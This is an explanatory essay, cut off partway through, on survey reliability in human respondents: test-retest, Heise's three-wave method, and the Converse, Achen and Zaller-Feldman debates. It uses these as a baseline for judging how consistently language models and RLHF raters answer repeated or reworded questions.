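# Human survey reliability as a baseline for the consistency of language models

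## What reliability means in survey research and in tests of language models

In survey research, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, and survey methodologists have spent decades studying how often their answers change and why. The same problem has now come up with large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to write replies to prompts. Researchers give these models personality questionnaires, opinion polls and moral dilemmas, and the answers often shift with details that ought to make no difference. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) collects cases of models endorsing both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", and of moral judgments swinging when the label "Case 1" becomes "(A)".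 Researchers usually conclude from such results that the model is inconsistent.

How serious a model's inconsistency is depends on how consistently people answer under the same conditions. The score that people get on the same consistency measure as the model is called a human baseline. Suppose a model keeps 80% of its answers after someone rewords the questions. The model has a problem if people keep 98% of theirs, but people share that problem if they keep only 78%. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models alternate wordings of tests of sexism, racism and morality. Because a new wording can slightly alter the meaning of an item (one question or statement with its answer options), and so alter people's answers too, the researchers also collected human responses and calculated the average human consistency.

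### The classical model

Measurement theory splits every answer into two parts:

Y = τ + ε

Y is the observed answer, τ the true score and ε the error. The true score is the average answer a respondent would give if asked the question many times independently. It can still be inaccurate, since a man who understates his drinking by the same amount every time has a true score lower than the amount he drinks. Error covers whatever differs from one asking to the next, such as a misread word, a noisy room, or an arbitrary choice between "agree" and "strongly agree".

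Nobody can observe either part for a single answer. Across many respondents, though, the two parts leave separate traces in the variance, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with true scores, the variance of the answers is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the first part's share of the total:

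R = Var(τ) / Var(Y)

Reliability runs from 0, where all differences between respondents are noise, to 1, where none are. Danner (2016), in *Reliability*, a methods guide from the German social science institute GESIS, notes that no threshold is binding, but that researchers often accept 0.70 for studies of groups and regard anything above 0.90 as high. Lower reliability makes an individual's score much less certain. Danner gives the example of a person who scores 111 on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15. With a reliability of 0.90, the 95% interval around that score runs from 102 to 120. With a reliability of 0.50, it runs from 90 (slightly below average) to 132 (exceptional).

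Reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to total variance, so it depends on who is answering. An item with an error variance of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.9/1.2, or 0.75, in a mixed population with a true-score variance of 0.9. In a group of like-minded people with a true-score variance of 0.1, its reliability drops to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, even though they answer no more erratically. Danner therefore treats reliability as a property of a measurement in a given sample, not of the questionnaire itself.

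### Repeating, rewording and adding items

Researchers cannot observe true scores, so they estimate reliability by comparing answers that should have the same true score. The most direct method is test-retest, in which researchers ask the same respondent the same item again. If the true score has not changed and the two errors are independent, the two answers share only the true score, so their covariance is Var(τ). If the errors also have the same variance both times, the correlation between the answers equals R.

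Antoun and Cernat (2026) point out in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* that using the correlation between interview and reinterview to measure reliability normally requires assuming that true scores have not changed and that respondents have forgotten their earlier answers. Both assumptions are hard to meet at once, because respondents are more likely to remember their answers after a short gap and true scores are more likely to change over a long one. Survey researchers therefore distinguish reliability, which is how little noise there is in a survey's measurement of true scores, from stability, which is how little the true scores themselves change over time.

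Separating reliability from stability takes at least three interviews. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) separates the two for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households, using a model that Heise published in 1969. In that model, the correlation between neighbouring waves is reliability times stability, and the correlation between the first and third waves is reliability times the stabilities of both intervals. Multiplying the two neighbouring correlations and dividing by the correlation between the outer waves cancels the stabilities and leaves reliability. For example, if reliability is 0.80 and stability is 0.90 per interval, neighbouring waves correlate at 0.72 and the outer waves at 0.648, and 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.80. A researcher who had only the outer waves would estimate reliability at about 0.65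 and mistake real changes of opinion for measurement error. The method assumes that reliability stays constant and that the first wave affects the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings doubted that this held for employment status during the recession of 2007–09.

For a language model, the matching procedure is to run the same prompt several times. Answers can differ because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software then samples one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely option, by raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling. If a model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, a temperature of 0.15 turns that into roughly 94 to 6, and a temperature of 3 into 53 to 47. At temperature 0, the most likely option should be chosen every time, but Lin explains that outputs can still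 vary because of rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure, and unannounced updates to the model.

Lin recommends between 5 and 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, each in a fresh session so that earlier conversation can't affect the answers. Fresh sessions remove the memory problem found in human retests. There is also almost no true change between runs, except when the model is updated without notice. Lin treats consistency across model versions as a separate category with no parallel in classical measurement theory. In the terms of the classical model, however, an update looks much like a change in the true score, which would make consistency across versions a matter of stability.

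A second approach, parallel forms, uses differently worded versions of an item that are meant to measure the same thing. For a model, this means paraphrased prompts, or prompts that differ in punctuation, answer labels or the order of the options. The correlation between the versions equals reliability only if both measure exactly the same true score with the same amount of error, and Danner warns that such versions are hard to write. Much of the argument over model consistency is about this problem, because when a model answers two paraphrases differently, its answers alone cannot show whether the model is inconsistent or the paraphrases differ slightly in meaning. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* sensibly uses the human baseline only for reworded items. For reversed answer options and altered end-of-sentence symbols, which earlier research had found to matter little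 to people, its standard is that nearly all answers should stay the same.

Internal consistency, the third source of evidence, needs only one sitting. It is how strongly answers to different items on one scale correlate across respondents, and it is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. Researchers testing a model ask it a set of related items and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. The method assumes that errors on different items are unrelated, so that answers correlate only because they reflect the same true score. That assumption is doubtful when a model completes a whole questionnaire in one conversation, because it can see its earlier answers. Lin therefore advises suspicion of very high values, since the model may be producing one coherent story rather than answering each item separately.

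### One model or many simulated people

Reliability compares differences between respondents with noise, so it depends on who the respondents are. Researchers question language models in two roles. In the first, the model answers as itself, and the aim is to describe its own tendencies. In the second, the model stands in for a population. The researcher gives it hundreds of persona prompts, each describing a person, such as a 45-year-old strong Republican, and the model answers as that person would. Each described person is a simulated respondent.

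Simulated respondents fit the classical model well, and the natural coefficient for them is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance within respondents)

The variance within respondents is the spread of one respondent's repeated answers. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) computed this ratio without repeated runs. They could read the probability of each answer option directly from the open models they studied, and those probabilities determine both variances.

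The ICC depends on how much people differ from one another, as well as on how consistently each person answers. Suppose half of a simulated public says yes to a yes/no item with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The variance between people is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.09, so the ICC is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If everyone instead says yes with probability 0.9, the variance within people is still 0.09, but the variance between them is zero, and so is the ICC. In both publics, two answers from the same person match 82% of the time.

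The distinction between the two variances matters in practice. Bang and colleagues found that simulated publics follow party lines too closely, with opinions on unrelated issues correlating far more than they do among people. Raising the temperature weakens these correlations by making each simulated person's answers more erratic. With this and similar remedies, retest reliability on one open model, Qwen, was only 33–59% of the human level, which was the correlation between two interviews ten days apart. Some real respondents will have changed their minds between interviews, whereas a simulated respondent's two answers come from one fixed set of probabilities. Bang and colleagues therefore call the human figure a lower bound on reliability, which means a simulated public that matches it may still be noisier than people are.

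A model that answers as itself is a harder case because it is only one respondent. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* explains that reliability is defined across individuals, so a single individual has none. Treating a hundred runs of one prompt as a hundred respondents does not help, because the runs all have the same true score, like the members of the public in which everyone says yes with probability 0.9. The expected ICC is therefore zero, even if 99 of the 100 answers agree.

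One solution is to compare many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats each model as one respondent and examines how much of the variation in benchmark scores comes from real differences between models. This helps evaluate the benchmark but gives little information about whether any particular model is consistent. Another option is to correlate a single model's answers across items from one run to the next, but the result depends on how different the items are. A questionnaire that mixes statements nearly everyone accepts with statements nearly everyone rejects will produce a high correlation even for a fairly noisy respondent. For a single model, a simpler measure is agreement, the share of answers that stay the same.

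### Agreement and correlation

Agreement and reliability are easy to confuse because both describe repeated answers and are usually reported as a number between 0 and 1. *When to use agreement versus reliability measures* (2006) describes agreement as how close repeated results are to one another, and reliability as how well a measurement can distinguish between people despite its errors.

Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no item twice. Ninety say yes both times, five switch from yes to no, and five switch from no to yes. Agreement is 0.90. On each occasion 95% said yes, so if the two answers were unrelated, 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, would have said yes twice. The actual figure is a shade lower, and the correlation comes out at about −0.05. Not one of the five people who said no the first time said it again. The item produces steady totals and reveals nothing about who holds the minority view.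 With the same number of switchers on an evenly divided item, the picture is entirely different:

| Item | Yes twice | No twice | Switched | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 90 | 0 | 5 each way | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Evenly divided | 45 | 45 | 5 each way | 0.90 | 0.80 |

This happens in real data too. *Determining known-group validity and test-retest reliability in the PEQ (personalized exercise questionnaire)* reports an item with agreement of 0.95 across 42 surveys but a Cohen's kappa of −0.03. Kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is the agreement beyond what random answering at the same overall rates would produce, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond that level. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows that kappa can be low because most answers fall in one category. In its example, two examiners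 agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when almost all the shared verdicts were "yes", and 0.77 when the same 53 agreements were split evenly between "yes" and "no".

A model's agreement of 0.90 and a human retest correlation of 0.75 do not show that the model is more consistent than people, because the two numbers measure different things. On an item where most people choose the same answer, the same human respondents could have scored well above 0.90 on agreement. Agreement also depends on the number of answer options, since two random answers match half the time on a yes/no item but one time in seven on a seven-point scale. A fair human baseline must use the same statistic, items and answer options as the model's test.

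### Reliability and validity

A measurement can be consistent without being valid, that is, without capturing what it is supposed to capture, and repeating it cannot establish validity. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the examples of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high and a language model that judges pairs of answers and favours whichever comes first. Averaging repeated measurements does not remove this kind of error, so an analysis of random error misses it. Swapping the order of the two answers exposes the language model's bias, because the model then picks the other answer.

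High consistency can even be a sign that answers are not valid. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models fill in workplace questionnaires as simulated versions of real Lithuanian employees. The models' answers tended to be too consistent with one another and to vary too little, which inflates internal-consistency coefficients relative to the human data. A prediction model fitted to the simulated answers did worse on real employees than guessing the average.

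Some changes in wording should change the answer. Lin cites a puzzle about false beliefs on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, went from 97.5% correct to 0% when the object in the story was on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is in plain view, so the two stories call for different answers. A model that kept its old answer would fail in this way, but it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only unchanged answers.

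## How stable people's answers are, and why they change

Most evidence on how consistently people answer survey questions comes from panel studies, in which interviewers ask the same respondents some of the same questions again weeks or years later. The first large panels suggested that many Americans had no settled views on major political issues, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether that is true. This dispute affects how to interpret a human baseline, because a changed answer looks the same in the data whether the respondent had no opinion, struggled with a vague question or hesitated between two views.

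### How often people repeat themselves

In 1956 the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a national sample of Americans, and it interviewed 1,132 of them again in both 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse compared their answers to questions about policy, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, Smith (1981) reports that answers two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 (tau-b, a coefficient suited to ordered answer categories). Answers four years apart typically correlated just as strongly. The overall results barely changed, so many people must have switched sides in both directions, with their changes cancelling out.

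The General Social Survey (GSS) ran retests in the 1970s with much shorter gaps. In 1973 its staff tried to reach 315 of that year's respondents again by telephone. They completed a second interview with 227, on average 47 days after the first, and a third with 195, at about 80 days. A similar study in 1974 also ended with 195 people. *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* (Smith and Stephenson, 1979) found that more than 97% of people gave the same answer twice about fixed facts of their present lives, such as their year of birth. About 80–85% did so for attitudes and for judgments of their own lives, such as how happy they were.

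Even those attitude figures overstate how consistent people's answers are, because Smith and Stephenson reduced every item to two categories and left out the "don't know" answers. Both steps tend to raise agreement. On an evenly divided item with two categories, 80% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only 0.60.

The stability of attitudes also varied a good deal by topic. In the 1972 retest, agreement averaged 92% on crime, 89% on race relations and 88% on abortion, but 79% on whether other people are basically decent and 76% on civil liberties. Smith and Stephenson attribute the pattern to how concrete and prominent the issues were. Crime and race relations were in the news, whereas the civil liberties items concerned hypothetical situations that few respondents had reason to think about.

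Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude items from five panels, each with three interviews. They combined the two GSS panels, and the other three came from the Michigan election studies:

| Panel | Gap between interviews | People | Items | Mean reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election study, 1956–60 | 24 months | 1,132 | 9 | 0.505 |
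| Election study, 1972–76 | 24 months | 1,320 | 51 | 0.505 |
| Election study, 1980 | 4 months | 769 | 23 | 0.692 |
| GSS retests, 1973 and 1974 | 2 months | 195 in each | 13 | 0.721 |

In the two-year panels, about half of the variation in answers was noise, but reliability differed widely between items. In the 1950s panel, the question about which party people identified with had a reliability of 0.885, while the eight policy questions, put to the same respondents in the same interviews, averaged 0.458. Across all the panels, after an adjustment for the gap between interviews, items about candidates averaged 0.72, policy items 0.54, and items about whether ordinary people can influence the government 0.48, the lowest. Reliability rose steadily with schooling and was lower among older respondents.

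Later GSS panels show a similar spread. Hout and Hastings's *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* (2016) covers 293 items from panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Reliability was above 0.85 for 62 items and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 71. The other 160, more than half, fell below the usual benchmark of 0.70. Questions about demographic and religious facts were the most reliable, and subjective questions were generally less so.

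There is no single figure for how consistent people are, because it depends on the question. A language model would look better compared with people's answers on obscure policy questions than with their answers on party identification, so someone could skew the comparison by choosing which questions to use.

### Telling error from change

With only two interviews, researchers cannot tell a mistaken answer from a real change of mind. Smith and Stephenson give an example in which 10% of people really switch sides on a yes/no item between interviews, and 10% of the answers in each interview are wrong. Researchers would see 24.4% of answers change, more than twice the true figure. They would also miss some of the real switches because an error cancelled them.

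In its 1972 and 1973 retests, the General Social Survey asked people why their answers to 17 items had changed. The interviewer read out the old answer whenever the new one differed and asked for an explanation. Changed circumstances or opinions accounted for almost half of the differences. Misunderstandings, guesses and mistakes by respondents, interviewers and coders accounted for about two-fifths, and the rest were unclear. But some people also said that their opinion or situation had changed when the question was about a fixed fact, such as where they had lived at 16. Since people can evidently explain a change that never happened, their explanations are weak evidence of why answers to the other items changed.

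The statistical remedy is Heise's three-interview method. With r12 for the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on, the formula is:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

Suppose answers from neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.60, and answers from the first and third interviews correlate at 0.50. Reliability is then 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 0.72. Stability over each interval is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83.

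The method assumes that reliability is constant and that errors in different interviews are unrelated. The first assumption seems fairly safe, since Alwin and Krosnick also estimated a version that let reliability vary and found few differences. The second is less safe because memory, or a wish to appear consistent, can carry an error from one interview to the next, as Alwin (1989) describes in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*. Suppose that in the example above, memory raises the correlation between neighbouring interviews from 0.60 to 0.65 but has faded by the third interview, so that the outer correlation stays at 0.50. The formula then gives 0.65 × 0.65 / 0.50, or about 0.85, when the item's reliability is only 0.72.

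Measuring reliability by repeated interviews also assumes that the interviews don't change people's opinions. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part once changes later answers to at least some GSS items.

Finally, the method assumes that opinions in the first interview affect those in the third only through the second. This fits people who change their minds and keep the new view until something else changes it, but not people who drift from a long-held view for a while and then return to it. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compared these two patterns on 183 GSS items. The results were complicated, but they fitted temporary drift around a settled view better than lasting changes of mind.

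Alwin and Krosnick's estimates suggest that such problems matter in practice. The average reliability of their policy items fell as the gap between interviews grew, from 0.725 in the two-month GSS panels to 0.613 in the four-month panel and less than 0.50 in the two-year panels. If the formula removed real change completely, the gap would make no difference. The items were not the same in every panel, which may explain some of the decline. Alwin and Krosnick suspect that much of it arises because people remember their earlier answers when the gap is short, and they regard the estimates from longer gaps as more accurate. If they are right, a short retest, such as the two-week one that Park and colleagues used as a human baseline for simulated respondents, overstates people's consistency.

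Temporary drift would also make answers more consistent over short intervals than long ones, even if people didn't remember their earlier answers. If a shift in mood lasts two months, it will affect both answers when the interviews are a few weeks apart, and will look like part of the person's true score. If the interviews are two years apart, the same shift can affect only one answer, and will look like error. The measurement error that researchers report from a long panel may therefore include opinions that people sincerely held at the time.

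### Converse: many people have no opinion to report

Converse doubted that real change could explain the answers in the 1956–60 panel. If people had been changing their minds steadily, answers four years apart should have correlated less than answers two years apart, and they mostly did not. Heise's formula leads to the same conclusion. If the correlations between the three waves are all 0.40, reliability is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.40, or 0.40, and stability is perfect, so all of the inconsistency would be noise.

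Converse explained unstable answers with the black-and-white model, which divides the public into people who have a real opinion and give it every time, and people who have none and pick an answer at random in each interview. In this model, nobody's opinion changes. Converse called the missing opinions non-attitudes, and argued that people without an opinion answer anyway to hide their ignorance or oblige the interviewer.

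The model makes a testable prediction. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes/no item, of whom 400 have a real opinion and 600 in effect toss a coin. Between the first two interviews, about 300 of the coin-tossers will switch sides and 300 will repeat their answer by chance. Everyone who switched is therefore a coin-tosser, and only half of them (150) will repeat their second answer in the third interview. Among the 700 who kept their answer, all 400 people with opinions and half of the 300 coin-tossers will repeat it in the third interview, which makes 550 in total. The correlation between the second and third interviews should be zero among the switchers and about 0.57 among the rest.

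According to Smith, Converse's version of this calculation predicted the results for the power and housing item almost perfectly. It fit the other items closely enough to suggest that only a few real changes of opinion had also occurred. On this interpretation, up to 80% of people had no real position on the most extreme item.

Other evidence supports the idea that people give opinions they do not have. In a 1978 experiment on the GSS, interviewers asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said "don't know" was 4.7% when the interviewer did not mention that option and 22.4% when the interviewer offered it. Smith also cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of people gave an opinion on how important it was to balance the budget, although a quarter of the sample did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time and another 8% wrongly believed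 that it was. The poll is weaker evidence, because a person can sensibly favour balanced budgets without following the current one. A study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, provides stronger evidence, as between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it.

Smith's main objection is that the concept of a non-attitude is vague. Converse's descriptions cover people who have no idea what a question refers to, people who understand it but do not care, and apparently also people who have never considered the issue and form a sincere view on the spot. It is unclear whether they also cover people with weak or confused opinions. Smith concludes that attitudes and non-attitudes lie on a continuum. The black-and-white model leaves out the middle of this continuum because it allows only perfectly consistent answers and purely random ones. Converse later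 made a similar concession by treating the firmness of an attitude as a matter of degree.

### Achen: the questions are vague

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that people have real opinions but give inconsistent answers because survey questions and their answer options are too vague to capture those opinions precisely. Alwin and Krosnick give the example of someone who thinks abortion should be legal only when the mother's life is in danger, but who is asked simply whether they favour or oppose legal abortion. Neither answer fits, so the person may choose one this year and the other next year without changing their view. When Achen estimated this error in Converse's panel and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

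That result alone does not refute Converse, since people who answer at random also produce error, and correcting for error removes their contribution too. Achen therefore examined whether some kinds of people gave noisier answers than others. If non-attitudes were the cause, poorly informed people should have given much noisier answers, but the differences were slight.

The disagreement lasted so long partly because the two accounts can predict identical data. Suppose the same 1,000 people all have a fixed opinion, but each gives the wrong answer about 18% of the time because the question is vague. About 700 will give the same answer in the first two interviews, and 550 of those will repeat it in the third. Of the 300 who switch, 150 will repeat their second answer in the third interview. The black-and-white model produced the same numbers, so on an evenly divided yes/no item, even a perfect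 fit over three interviews is no evidence for Converse over Achen. A fourth interview separates the accounts only slightly. About 475 people would give the same answer all four times on Converse's account, compared with 445 on Achen's.

Researchers therefore had to look for other kinds of evidence, some of which favours Achen. Among the seven-point scales in Alwin and Krosnick's data, those with a label on every point had a mean reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for those with labels only at the ends. This suggests that clearer answer options reduce noise, although there were only 13 scales, on different topics.

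Converse replied that the Michigan team had written reliable questions on other subjects, so it was unlikely to have written bad ones about policy. He also pointed to a 1958 study in which candidates for Congress gave much more coherent sets of answers than the public did. Achen noted that the candidates had received revised questions, because the originals were too simplistic for them to answer. Smith adds that nobody had interviewed those candidates twice, so their consistency over time was a guess. Later studies asked both groups identical questions more than once, and political elites' answers were still much more stable than the public's. It is hard to see how vague questions alone could produce that result.

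Alwin and Krosnick point out that both accounts could be true. Some people may have no opinion on an issue while others have one that the question fails to capture.

### Zaller and Feldman: people have several opinions at once

Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, were dissatisfied with both accounts. Converse had never explained what it means for an attitude to be well formed. The measurement-error models treated two-thirds or more of the variance in typical attitude items as error, with little explanation of what the error was. Zaller and Feldman proposed that people seldom have one fixed opinion on a political issue. They have a mix of partly conflicting ideas and concerns, called considerations, and answer according to whichever ones come to mind.

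They took the idea partly from the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who had interviewed 28 people in depth. One of them could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people did not deserve their money, but he was also angry at people who lived on welfare and refused to work. He might well give different answers on different days, but it would be odd to say that he had no opinion or had misunderstood the question.

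To see whether this was common, Zaller and Feldman used a telephone survey from 1987. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and to 360 of them again in June, and asked about three issues: guaranteed living standards, aid to Black Americans, and the level of government services. Half the respondents answered each question and then described what had been on their minds, while the other half said what the question brought to mind before they answered it. Coders recorded which side of the issue each remark supported.

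Almost everyone had something relevant to say. People who spoke before answering made about four substantive remarks per issue, and even the least informed usually made one or two. This counts against a strict reading of Converse, which implies that many of them should have had nothing to say. About 40% of people made remarks on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two interviews. Part of that increase arises because people who say more have more chances to contradict themselves, and the open-ended questions may also have created some doubts. The study was a poor test of whether mixed feelings cause changed answers, because respondents changed fewer answers than usual. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to the short gap between interviews and the amount of discussion.

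The considerations account fits easily into the classical model. Suppose someone has seven reasons to support a policy and three to oppose it, and answers according to whichever reason comes to mind first. This person will say yes 70% of the time, and two independent answers will match 58% of the time. The 70% is the true score, and the error comes from which reason comes to mind. This person's answers are very inconsistent, but repeating the question enough times would reveal a real leaning. In 1987 Zaller and Feldman tentatively suggested that a single dominant consideration usually decides the answer. In later work they described people as sampling from their considerations.

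### Later tests

A three-interview panel provides three correlations, and Heise's model uses them to estimate three quantities: reliability and the stability over each of the two intervals. It can therefore match almost any set of results exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that its assumptions are correct. Five interviews provide ten correlations for five unknowns, so the model can fail to fit the results. Feldman used a five-interview panel for this reason in *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1990). The study found evidence for both non-attitudes and measurement error, but neither explained all the results. Feldman concluded that a third interpretation was needed.

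Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, revived Achen's position. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, which reduces random error. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and they concluded that stable opinions are widespread, at least on broad areas of policy. Stability differed only modestly between people who knew a lot about politics and people who knew little, with correlations about 0.15 apart.

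Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, objected that averaging reduces random noise whatever its source. It smooths out a person's wavering as well as the effects of a badly worded question, so the improvement does not show which was there. They also thought that earlier researchers had measured the wrong kind of knowledge by testing general facts about politics and government. They argued that stable opinions should depend instead on knowing which positions belong to which political side.

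They tested this on several American and British panels. The clearest example comes from 475 people in the 1972–76 election panel, who had answered four questions on economic policy and had also said where the presidential candidates stood on the same issues. Averaging worked as expected, and the correlation over four years rose from 0.43 for a single item to 0.61 for all four. General knowledge made little difference to the four-item average, with correlations of 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable. Knowing where the candidates stood made a large one:

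| Issues on which the respondent placed the candidates correctly in both interviews | Correlation over four years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.88 |

Some of this difference could arise even if both groups were equally noisy, because correlations are higher in groups whose members disagree more with one another, and people who follow politics closely may hold more varied views. However, Freeder and colleagues found similar results with other measures of stability. They do not claim that the knowledge itself makes opinions stable, since people who already care about an issue may learn where the candidates stand on it. Their argument depends only on the large difference in stability between people who answered the same questions. A defender of Achen could reply that politically aware people understand vague questions better. That may be true, but then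 vagueness would depend on the respondent as well as the wording.

Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20–40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues, mostly people who know the parties' positions and agree with their own party. By contrast, *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* finds surprisingly stable preferences in the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. It uses panel data and a statistical model that separates people's views on a subject from the effects of question format.

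All three explanations are probably right about some people. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, estimated how many people behaved in each way on 544 items from ten panels. On every issue, some people's answers were stable. Many others' answers varied a great deal in the short run, although average opinion was steady over the long run. A human baseline therefore depends as much on the choice of respondents as on the choice of items. The four economic questions from the 1970s would give a baseline of 0.36 or 0.88, depending on whether the respondents knew where the candidates stood.

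### Do the people who train models have preferences?

The same dispute now extends to the training of language models. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's replies, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the model to produce replies that the second program scores highly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on Converse to argue that some of these ratings are non-attitudes, which would mean that the models are partly learning from noise.

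PRISM, a public collection of ratings on a 100-point scale, includes 683 cases in which the same person rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, or 20%, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person saw the greeting "Hello" and a standard friendly reply on three occasions, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked more closely at 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They attributed another 14 to preferences people had constructed on the spot. In one of these, a person rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another, much as Zaller and Feldman would expect. Of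 the other five cases, four were apparent mistakes and one was a real but unsettled opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the ratings disagreed, so the 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of those disagreements but a far smaller share of all ratings. The classification also relies on their judgment of what people could plausibly care about, and it cannot show what a particular person was thinking. Converse's panel had the same limitation. Non-attitudes are also easy to find in ratings of a greeting, because nobody expects people to have deep convictions about it.

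The second collection, PluriHarms, is more worrying because it concerns safety. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

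Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and does not simply average out. At least part of the gap could have another explanation, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Harsh raters will therefore tend to look more reliable whether or not their opinions are firmer. Carelessness is also a possible explanation, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

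They locate the problem mainly in value-laden or ambiguous judgments, and expect most people to have a stable preference when one reply is clearly better than another. They recommend that developers repeat a small share of items during data collection, which in effect retests the raters. Nobody has yet shown that discarding or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better model.

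## Asking a model the same question twice

People who answer a question differently in two interviews may have changed their minds, misread the question or been in a different mood. Most of these explanations do not apply to a language model that receives the same prompt twice in separate sessions. Its answers can still differ, but more because of software than opinions. Some models, but not all, repeat their answers far more often than people do.

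### What can change between two runs

The main source of variation is the random sampling of answers. If the options have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the chance that two independent runs give the same answer is

agreement = p1² + p2² + …

A model that answers "yes" with probability 88% and "no" with probability 12% will repeat its answer 79% of the time. With probabilities of 98% and 2%, it will do so 96% of the time. An average repeat rate over many items doesn't show how these probabilities vary between items. A model would also average 96% if it never changed its answer on 92% of yes/no items and chose at random, with equal odds, on the rest.

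If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the software samples the reasoning piece by piece, as it does the answer, and a different phrase early on can lead to a different conclusion. Similarly, when a model fills in a whole questionnaire in one reply, one unusual answer near the start may shift many later ones.

Even at temperature 0, rounding errors can differ between runs, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. These tiny differences can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

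Unannounced updates are harder to rule out, because a provider can replace a model without changing the name researchers use to request it. In their study of simulated Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė logged the model name, version and full text of every reply, so anyone who repeats the study can check for such a change. Models can also become wholly or nearly unavailable between rounds of data collection, as four of their 37 did.

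Researchers' software can create false consistency. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's program stored each reply and reused it for identical requests. This saves money, but it would have made every retest look perfectly consistent. They avoided the problem by giving each repeat a new random seed, the number that determines the random draw.

A model's true score is fixed unless the model is updated, so a retest in a fresh session measures only error. A human retest after two weeks is also affected by real changes in the person, which lower the correlation between the two answers, and by memory of the first answer, which raises it. The two retests would measure the same thing only if these effects canceled out.

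### Retesting people and their simulations

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, retested both people and simulations of them. Their participants were 1,052 US adults. A 2026 revision added results from a newer model.

In the summer of 2024, each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They then answered 177 items from the General Social Survey and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. The second round, about two weeks later, repeated everything except the interview. Of the 1,458 people whom the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first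 round, 72% finished the second. Those who came back may have been more careful than those who dropped out, which would make people look slightly more consistent than they are.

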